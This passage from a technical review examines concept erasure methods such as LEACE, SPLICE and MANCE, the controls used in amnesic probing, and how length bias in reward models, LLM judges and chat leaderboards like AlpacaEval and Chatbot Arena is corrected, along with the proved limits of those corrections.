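| LEACE | 0.82 (x₁ − 0.6x₂) | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| SPLICE | 1.56 (x₁ − 0.6x₂) | 1.00 | 0.20 |

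SPLICE restores the covariance by turning up the volume on what is left. The noise gets louder too, so a refitted probe gains nothing.

Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. As Holstege and colleagues weakened the regularization, the difference in accuracy between the erasers disappeared. On the original Bias in Bios data, with all 28 professions, accuracy after refitting was 81.5% to 81.6% for all three erasers, the same as without erasure, because the professions are less closely tied to gender in that dataset. Pont and Garth measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of target and concept. LEACE and SPLICE scored the same on three of four datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth.

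The loss common to both methods can be severe. In the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds, erasing the background with either method lowered the worst group's accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%. Pont and Garth raised this to 74% by first training a transformation that reduces the overlap between bird and background, then applying LEACE. An invertible linear transformation couldn't have changed the squared-correlation loss, since it leaves the best linear predictions the same. Their improvement must therefore come from changing what a linear probe can predict, not from a better choice of projection.

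The choice of projection matters when a researcher can't refit the model that uses the edited activations. For example, the later layers of a frozen language model have fixed weights, so the scale of the edited activations affects the output. The choice also matters with regularization, because an amplified feature needs smaller weights.

### Is a stronger effect a sign of preservation?

Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", measuring how much more likely the model was to continue with "he" than with "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and a factual score, for how strongly its meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the stereotype score from the last layer, using SPLICE to try to protect the factual score. The two scores were uncorrelated in the professions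 used for testing.

The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Eraser | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Factual, Llama 2 7B | Factual, Llama 2 13B | Factual, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 20.20 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 4.81 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 16.32 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 33.24 | 13.43 |

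All three methods nearly eliminate the stereotype effect, and even reverse it slightly. SPLICE keeps the strongest factual effect in every model, as Holstege and colleagues intended. In both Llama 2 models, however, the factual effect ends up larger than before the edit. An edit that left factual gender alone would have kept the coefficient at 15.71, but it rose to 24.27, which means that the model's output now depends more on factual gender.

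The results vary widely when the erasers act on several layers, so it is hard to say that they always preserve the factual coefficient. When applied to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE gives a coefficient of 78.17 and LEACE gives 26.12. When applied to the last five, SPLICE gives 15.09, which is close to the original value.

A geometric bound helps to explain the increase. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove that if two directions have a cosine of ρ, a linear map that keeps one unchanged while removing the other must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. SPLICE does this in the whitened space, so the bound applies to it. If the directions coincide or are opposite, no linear map can keep one and remove the other. Samanta and colleagues also trained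 small networks in which two features, A and B, used opposite ends of the same axis. LEACE made B undetectable (its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50) but more than doubled the networks' error on A.

Holstege and colleagues made the amplification visible by applying the erasers directly to the pixels of face photographs. They erased the concept of smiling and protected the concept of glasses in a sample where the two labels agreed for 90% of the images. SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lightened it for people who didn't.

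SPLICE may also protect covariance that comes from the concept it erases. In the two-dimensional example, x₂ is only length plus noise, but its covariance with difficulty is 0.6 because difficulty correlates with length. SPLICE preserves this covariance by replacing x₂ with 0.94(x₁ − 0.6x₂), so a feature that had no direct connection to difficulty now has one. If the correlation between difficulty and length was an artefact of where the problems came from, SPLICE has kept a covariance as large as the one the artefact produced, but now gets it from x₁.

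The same could have happened in the Llama experiment. If stereotype and factual scores correlate among the professions used for fitting, part of the covariance with the factual score comes from activations that respond only to stereotypes. SPLICE must compensate for that part by strengthening the response to factual gender. The published results don't distinguish this explanation from others, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance is best. They also warn that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small. On a pronoun-resolution task, accuracy with SPLICE fell as they applied it to more layers.

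SPLICE has little advantage over LEACE for a researcher who only wants to know whether activations carry information beyond a covariate. A refitted, unregularized probe gives the same answer with either method, and a regularized or frozen probe may do better with SPLICE only because the features are larger in scale.

### Nonlinear traces and MANCE

Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that nonlinear probes will fail. For example, two groups can have the same mean but different spreads, which a small neural network can detect. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured what LEACE leaves behind in 39 combinations of a language model and a concept. In the combinations where a related control concept lost at most one point of accuracy, a newly trained neural network still beat always guessing the most common label by an average of 19.1 percentage points.

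MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) tries to remove this information while keeping each edited activation close to ones that real text produces. It repeats the following steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and find the direction in which each activation would have to move to change the prediction.
2. Find the activation's nearest neighbors among the original, unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
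3. Keep only the part of the movement that lies in those directions.
4. Move the activation, but by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbors.

Avitan and colleagues argue that erasing a concept damages others less if the edits stay within the range of natural activations. They compared erasers under fixed limits on how far accuracy on the control concept could fall. At a limit of one point, applying MANCE after LEACE cut the leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5. A version without the restriction to natural directions leaked more and exceeded the limits more often, which supports their argument.

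The correlated cases were still the hardest. With gender as the concept and profession as the control, their strongest variant reduced gender to chance in 3 of 13 language models at a limit of one point, and in 12 of 13 at five points. On photographs of faces, they erased each of 40 attributes in turn. At the stricter of two limits, the variant could stay within bounds for 39 attributes when the controls were the attributes least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. In the harder test, the controls for "male" included wearing lipstick, which had a correlation of about 0.8 with it.

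These figures may overstate how well multi-step methods work, because Avitan and colleagues scored every step on the test examples and reported the best one within the limit. The limits also cover only labeled control concepts. A profession probe that loses one point may now rely on other evidence, and erasure could have removed much more of the unlabeled concepts.

### Proved limits

No method that thoroughly erases a concept can completely spare a target that depends on it. For linear erasers, this limit follows from the definition of guardedness. A linear prediction from guarded activations is uncorrelated with the concept, so it can't explain the part of the target that correlates with the concept. If the target and concept correlate at ρ, at most 1 − ρ² of the target's variance can remain linearly decodable. At a correlation of 0.6, the ceiling is 64%, however well the network originally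 represented the target. The actual loss can be zero if the activations encoded only the part of the target uncorrelated with the concept.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that also applies to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that 80% of the answers on one site are correct and 30% on another, and that the activations contain no information about the site. Any classifier that uses these activations must then label the same share of answers as correct on both sites. If that share is 80%, it mislabels at least half the answers on the second site. Whatever the share, the two sites' error rates add up to at least 50 percentage points, the difference between the base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that at least one site must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference, here 25%.

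Even a perfect detector of correctness would fail the condition, because its output would reveal which site an answer probably came from. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* therefore considers a weaker requirement, equal error rates across groups, which a perfect predictor satisfies.

The loss can also be measured in bits. If the edited activations are independent of the concept, they can carry at most as much information about the target as the uncertainty that remains once the concept is known. When the two sites contribute equally many answers, correctness has 0.99 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the site reduces this to 0.80. After any perfect erasure, the activations therefore fall at least 0.19 bits short of determining correctness. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) study how much information a perfect eraser can keep and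 what the data must look like for perfect erasure to be possible. Their eraser guarantees perfect erasure only if the activations take finitely many values with a known distribution, which is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

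## What does a drop in performance after erasure show?

A probe can recover a property that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can erase the property inside the running network and see whether the output gets worse. A drop in performance is not enough to show use, because the output may also get worse if the edit was large or removed something correlated with the property.

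### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this test into a procedure with two controls. They applied it to grammatical properties in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the activations contain the property.
2. Erase the property with INLP, which repeatedly removes the directions that linear classifiers find.
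3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the measurement after removing equally many random directions instead.
5. Attach the true ("gold") labels of the property to the erased activations, retrain the prediction layer, and measure again.

With this procedure, researchers conclude that the network was using the property if erasure lowers performance more than random removal does and supplying the gold labels restores it. The random control should rule out the possibility that removing any directions, in the same number, would have lowered performance as much. The gold-label control should rule out the possibility that the drop came from losing other information, since the labels would not replace that information.

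BERT predicted visible words from its final activations with 94.12% accuracy. Erasing fine-grained part of speech, which has 45 categories, cut this to 12.31%, compared with 56.47% after random removal. Other properties were decodable but apparently unused. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this property raised word-prediction accuracy by 0.2 points.

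Elazar and colleagues also looked at which words the model got wrong, this time with the word hidden from it. Erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while random removal left it at 73%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In place of "and", "of" and "a", the model predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". This is better evidence than the overall drop, because a model that couldn't tell parts of speech apart should make this kind of mistake. But conjunctions and determiners are also very common words, so a model that had lost information about word frequency might make similar mistakes.

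### The 2025 replication

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and two gentler erasure methods, mean projection and LEACE. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

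| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, replication | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, dependency labels and fine part of speech now fail the test, because removing random directions does more damage than erasure. This doesn't show that BERT doesn't use them. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. That many random directions will normally span the whole space, so removing them leaves the prediction layer with nothing that depends on the text. For fine part of speech, INLP removed 765 directions in the replication and 585 in the original study. Dobrzeniecka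 and colleagues attribute this difference largely to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. The conclusion about fine part of speech therefore changed with the number of rounds INLP happened to run.

LEACE removes at most 45 directions here, and removing that many random directions hardly affects the model. All three properties pass. The results come from single runs, but the gaps of 4 to 23 points are probably too large to be explained by variation between runs.

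The choice of eraser also changes how important a property appears. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers performance by 32 points in the original study and by 4 with LEACE. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of eraser also changes where the model appears to rely on part of speech.

### Equal numbers of directions are not equal edits

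Counting directions is a poor way to match the size of two edits, because INLP's directions overlap and random ones rarely do. In the replication's version with hidden words, removing 738 INLP directions for dependency labels reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions) by only 425. The activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals after INLP and 0.19 after random removal, so random removal was the larger edit. With LEACE, random removal was the smaller edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.89 after erasing dependency labels, because activations vary more along grammatical directions than along random ones.

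Researchers can rule out the amount of variance removed as the sole cause of a drop by comparing it with the drop from erasing random directions along which the activations vary about as much. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used such energy-matched controls in 32 comparisons, and none reduced a network's above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4% of its original value.

### Random directions have no correlated concepts

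Erasing a random subspace for comparison, even one of the right size, controls only for the size of the edit. Erasing a concept also removes part of whatever correlates with the concept, and a random subspace has no such correlates.

Suppose one activation dimension equals the length Z of a problem statement and another equals the problem's difficulty S. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The network's output copies the difficulty dimension and ignores the length dimension. Erasing length with LEACE makes the first dimension constant and turns the second into S − 0.6Z. The output now has an error of 0.6Z, which has 36% of the original output's variance. If the activations have 768 dimensions with equal variance, removing a random direction produces an error with only about 0.1% of the output's variance.

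We would conclude from amnesic probing that the network uses length. The network does use information correlated with length, but its output would stay the same if the length changed and the difficulty did not.

INLP makes this problem worse because it relies on trained classifiers. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier may give weight to features that belong to the main task even when other features encode only the concept and predict it perfectly. The classifier is trained to maximize the gap between the two groups, and a task feature widens that gap if it happens to separate the examples nearest the boundary. INLP then removes part of the task feature along with the concept. They also applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, and the edited classifiers either began to use it or became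 less accurate. Accuracy can therefore drop after erasure even if the original classifier did not use the concept.

The same problem arises in language models. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined prompts that give a simulated user a trait related to risk. Erasing a four-dimensional subspace, fitted on personas that never mention risk, removed at least 80% of the prompts' effect on the questions they targeted. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had little effect. If a researcher had wrongly labeled the fitted subspace "attitude to risk", the comparison with random subspaces would not have revealed the error.

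Sometimes the erased variable and the signal of interest overlap completely. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. If all of a person's recordings have the same label, such as a diagnosis, erasing the person's identity necessarily erases the linear signal for the label too, so the study treats the drop in performance as undefined. The overlap can also be partial. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using LEACE to erase truthfulness in one domain also damages it in domains that share some of the same directions, but leaves other domains intact.

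*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares each erasure with three null controls: a random subspace, a target whose values have been shuffled between recordings, and pure noise. Shuffling breaks the target's link to the activations, but also its correlations with every other property of the recording. None of the three nulls has the real target's correlates, so more controls of the same type would not help show whether a drop in performance comes from removing the target or its correlates.

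If removing property A and removing property B change a model's behavior in the same way, we can't tell from the experiment which property the model was using. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe this ambiguity as a case of the Rashomon effect, in which several explanations fit equally well.

### Do the gold labels close the gap?

The gold-label control is meant to detect the loss of other properties, and it does detect severe damage. In the replication, adding dependency labels brought accuracy to 96.58% after LEACE but only 87.06% after INLP, so the labels could not make up for everything INLP had removed.

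But the control can miss the loss of a correlated concept. In the example of length and difficulty, the retrained layer receives S − 0.6Z from the erased activations and Z from the gold labels, so it can add 0.6Z back and recover difficulty exactly. The network then meets every criterion of amnesic probing for using length, although it never used length. Giving the layer the true difficulty instead would restore the output just as well, so restoration doesn't identify which property mattered. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may remove unrelated properties and that a model given the labels may "make up for the damage".

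The numbers are also hard to interpret because the labels can add information that the original model didn't have. Adding gold labels after LEACE brought accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83% for the three properties, above the unedited model's 94.12%. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to intact activations and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points. The right benchmark is therefore about 97% to 98%, and a result of 94% would mean some of the damage remained.

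When the word is hidden, the labels help even more. BERT alone correctly predicts 56.98% of hidden words, but with LEACE and gold labels it predicts 64% to 67%. Labeling a hidden word as a determiner, for example, leaves only a few likely candidates. The gain from the labels could hide a substantial loss from the erasure.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also had to change the prediction layer to attach the labels. With the changed layer, accuracy on LEACE-erased activations without labels was about 1% or less, compared with 71% to 90% in the main test. So the gains of about 96 points they report from adding gold labels after LEACE don't measure how much of the original damage the labels repaired.

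### Activations that no text produces

An edit can also hurt performance by giving later layers activations unlike any they processed in training. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". Erasing the subject's number should produce the activation of a sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, but English has no such sentence.

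Canby and colleagues evaluated edits using separate validation probes, trained on data in which the subject's grammatical number was independent of that of the nearest other noun. They scored edits from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes the other property. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push the activation toward the opposite grammatical number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

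INLP's low completeness may be partly due to the validation probes, which had never processed an activation without information about grammatical number. Canby and colleagues consider this the likely explanation. The network's later layers had not processed such activations either, so their errors after erasure may be caused by the unfamiliar input rather than the missing property.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

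Concept scrubbing increases this risk because it edits every layer. *LEACE* introduced it to stop later layers from rebuilding an erased concept. Scrubbing fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, computes the next layer from the edited activations, and repeats these steps through the last layer.

*LEACE* used the procedure to erase part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The table gives their loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model, so lower is better. The frequency baseline predicts each token from how common it is and ignores the context.

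| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspaces | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Frequency baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes these results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The random control supports this only by showing that removing a few arbitrary directions is harmless.

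The loss also depends on which eraser is used. Both LEACE and SAL prevent linear probes from detecting part of speech, but SAL raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.51 bits per byte more than LEACE does. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage and notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. The LEACE figure may also be an overestimate, because LEACE can remove concepts correlated with part of speech.

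After erasure, Pythia 6.9B has a loss of 3.57 bits, which is worse than the frequency baseline's 2.66. A model that lacked information but made the best use of what it had could match the baseline by ignoring the context. So at least 0.91 bits of the increase must come from later layers handling the edited activations badly, rather than from missing information of any kind. Pythia 6.9B also does worse than both the 1.4B and 12B models, so the scores follow no clear order by size, and it would be odd if the middle model relied most on part of speech.

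LLaMA 7B, at 1.73, stays well below its baseline, so we can't use the same argument to show that it was damaged. It may still have been, and we can't say how much of the 1.04-bit increase is due to part of speech.

### When erasure changes nothing

Unchanged performance is also ambiguous, because networks often store the same information more than once. In Jiang's example, the activation is (y, y) and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers read the first coordinate, performance collapses even though y is still present, but if they read the second, performance doesn't change even though the network uses y.

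Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained to track a quantity through a sequence. In a transformer that tracked how many brackets were open, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe still scored 100%. In networks that tracked parity (whether the string so far contains an odd or even number of ones), removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%.

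INLP reversed the second result. Across parity and a task on composing permutations, erasing the whole subspace removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten comparisons, while erasing random subspaces of equal size removed at most 4%. The conclusion is fairly safe because the erased quantity is the answer the network has to give. The same pattern would be weaker evidence if the erased quantity were a grammatical property, which is only one of many things that might help predict a word.

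The random control became useless when the subspaces were large. On the bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions in the activations, and removing 100 random directions lowered the networks' accuracy above chance by 31% to 64%. Jiang therefore compared INLP with random removal at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance with INLP and 4% with random removal.

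Even complete linear erasure can leave behavior unchanged. In one training run on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task, perhaps because it kept parity in a nonlinear form. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain why erasing them at the end of the network did no harm.

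### Protecting and testing specific concepts

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to keep correlated concepts in place while removing the one under study. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) does this by training a second copy of a language model to forget one concept while continuing to predict chosen control concepts. The paper describes a sentiment classifier that seems to depend on which politician an article mentions but may instead depend on the adjectives writers use for that politician. Whether to protect the adjectives depends on the causal graph the researcher assumes. If mentioning the politician changes the adjectives, protecting them is overcontrol for a researcher who wants to measure the politician's total effect.

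Another check is whether erasing a concept affects the tasks that need it and spares the others. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment separately from each layer of BERT. Billa first measured how much erasure shrank the distance between the activations of minimal pairs. At layer 11, the distance shrank by 9.9% for negation, 6.8% for sentiment and 3.1% for entailment, compared with 0.1% for energy-matched random directions. Any successful erasure should shrink the distance somewhat, because the two texts in a pair differ in the erased concept, so this measure alone is weak evidence that BERT uses the concept.

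Billa then ran five behavioral tasks and reports that 8 of 11 specificity checks passed. The three failures have different explanations:

- One negation task was so easy, with a baseline accuracy of 96.3%, that Billa considered it unable to show a drop.
- On another, erasing negation improved performance on average across the deeper layers, although at layer 6 it cut accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. Billa suggests that the edit removed misleading similarities between sentences.
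- Erasing entailment changed the activations more than the limit allowed. Billa counts three layers with a cosine similarity below 0.95, but only one of the three values listed, 0.941, is below it.

Billa treats the analysis as supporting evidence only, which seems right. Negation, sentiment and entailment are sensible concepts to test because they are easy to confuse in text, and a random control could not have shown whether erasing one of them damaged the others. But the five tasks cover only the concepts Billa included, so they might not have detected a loss of other information, such as topic or formality, when sentiment was erased.

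## Does correcting for length make quality scores more accurate?

Researchers also regress length out of scores that rate the quality of a model's answers. These scores come from reward models and model judges, which both often favor long answers. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between answers to give each answer a single number, which developers use to train chat models. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. If correcting a score for length removes some of the quality signal, that signal can't be recovered from other dimensions, because a score is a single number. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a new probe can sometimes recover a property from those the correction didn't change.

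### Why reward models and judges favor long answers

Reward models learn the preference for longer responses from their training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chat model to score well with a reward model, then greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length.

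Such a skew need not reflect a bias towards verbosity, as the documentation for *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, points out about its own data. The rejected answers there are more often short, but they also come mostly from smaller models.

Some LLM judges favor longer text even when the content is the same. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equally good answers, one of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. It preferred the elaborated answer every time. But it penalized answers padded with obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance rather than length.

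The strength of the preference varies between judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a susceptibility to length bias of 66.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 30.5 for o4-mini and 11.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where higher is worse. Developers have started to train against this bias, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs of overcorrection in some newer reward models.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

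AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the tested model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that this score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when they asked it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

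Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the two models' general strengths, γ_x is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect each model differently. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than large ones. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

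The correction treats length as an unwanted mediator, so the corrected score estimates a direct effect of the model on the verdict. It raised the score of one version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places.

The table compares the regression with two simpler corrections. The second column gives the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The third shows how much scores vary when models are told to be concise or verbose. The last shows how many percentage points a developer can gain by cutting poor answers to a few characters.

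| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with verbosity | Gain from cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression on length | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of win rates for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is the main evidence that the correction makes the scores more accurate, but it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. The Arena rankings used for comparison were not corrected for length, so the improvement suggests that the judge favored long answers more than human voters did. It can't show how much of the voters' preference for long answers was a mistake.

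The regression can overcorrect when answers are cut short. If a model's bad answers are all very short, the regression can attribute its losses to length and predict that longer versions would have won. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled estimate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ_m lowered the estimate to 12.2%. Truncation is an extreme case of a general problem, in which the regression attributes the effect of missing content to length.

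### Style control on chat leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that A beats B with probability logistic(β_A − β_B). In August 2024, LMSYS, the organization that ran the site, added differences in style to this regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), z₁ is the difference in length between two answers divided by their total length, then normalized. Before normalization, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The other three terms apply the same formula to the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS then ranks the models by their β values, as if their answers had the same style.

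Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out of the regression. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

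LMSYS acknowledges that length and real quality may be correlated. For example, writing out the steps can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression would attribute part of that improvement to style. LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

This kind of regression is still used. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that, in September 2025, controlled for length, formatting and the time an answer took to load. The automatic benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 has a length term in its Bradley-Terry model, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the benchmark to compare methods of training chat models to be less verbose. The control is optional, and the minimal example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for the Arena's rankings, fits strengths without any style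 terms.

Other recent methods try to change the judge's verdict directly. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the model Gemma 4 26B critiqued its first verdict for bias and then judged again, which raised its accuracy on a test of verbosity bias from 0.764 to 0.916. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), Zhao, Wang and Chen told judges to ignore cues such as citation formatting. They found that this can suppress bias but also make the judges less able to detect real differences in quality.

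### When longer answers are better

Xu and colleagues tested corrections on data where length was misleading and on data where it was informative. They used LLMBar, which contains pairs of answers with human labels. In some pairs, the worse answer was deliberately made attractive. In one subset of these, the longer answer was better in 13% of pairs, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose it in 40%. Correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86. In ordinary LLMBar pairs, the judge chose the longer answer about as often as people did, and the correction barely changed agreement (0.94 before, 0.93 after).

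Correcting for length made quality scores less accurate on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to be better, and the share of the best summaries that the method found fell from 0.52 to 0.43 after the correction. On another dataset, Nectar, the share fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because the reference rankings come from GPT-4, which itself ranks more detailed text higher.

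Corrections to reward models can fail in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods, one that balances the lengths of the training answers and one that trains the model to separate length from quality. Both methods weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

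### Can a judge's comparisons reveal its length bias?

One might hope to avoid this problem by collecting more verdicts and estimating the judge's bias from them. Xu and colleagues prove that this can't work if every answer has its own unknown quality. Their model is

P(judge prefers a to b) = logistic(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a covariate such as length or elaboration, c is the judge's preference for that covariate, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first.

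Suppose a long answer (x = 1) and a short one (x = 0) both have a quality of 2, and the judge's bias c is 1. The judge favors the long answer by 1 on the logistic scale. It would do the same if the long answer had a quality of 3 and the judge had no bias. In general, adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The verdicts therefore contain no information about how much of a long answer's apparent quality is real and how much is bias.

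Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed c and refitted all the qualities, the model fitted exactly as well as before. This was true of both the smallest sets and the largest, which had 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software can still return an estimate of c, because a Bayesian model uses prior assumptions as well as the data. With the usual priors, the estimate is close to the slope from regressing apparent quality on length, so the correction is a form of residualization. Ordinary residualization performed just as well in the main test. Both methods assume that real quality is uncorrelated with length. In simulations, correcting for length helped less as this correlation rose, and it made scores less accurate once the correlation reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

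The proof doesn't apply directly to Chatbot Arena, which estimates one strength per model from answers of varying length, so the votes can determine the length coefficient. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the coefficient still reflects voters' preference for quality as well as length.

One solution is to change what the judge compares. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in a terse and an elaborated version, and required the model to assign both the same quality. When the judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel and the verdict depends only on c and κ. The comparisons now contain information about the bias, so collecting more of them helps to estimate it. The method works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value.

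Another solution is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, which puts the rate of such errors at no more than about 6%. However, it applied a useful correction only 34% of the time with ten verdicts and 59% of the time with forty.

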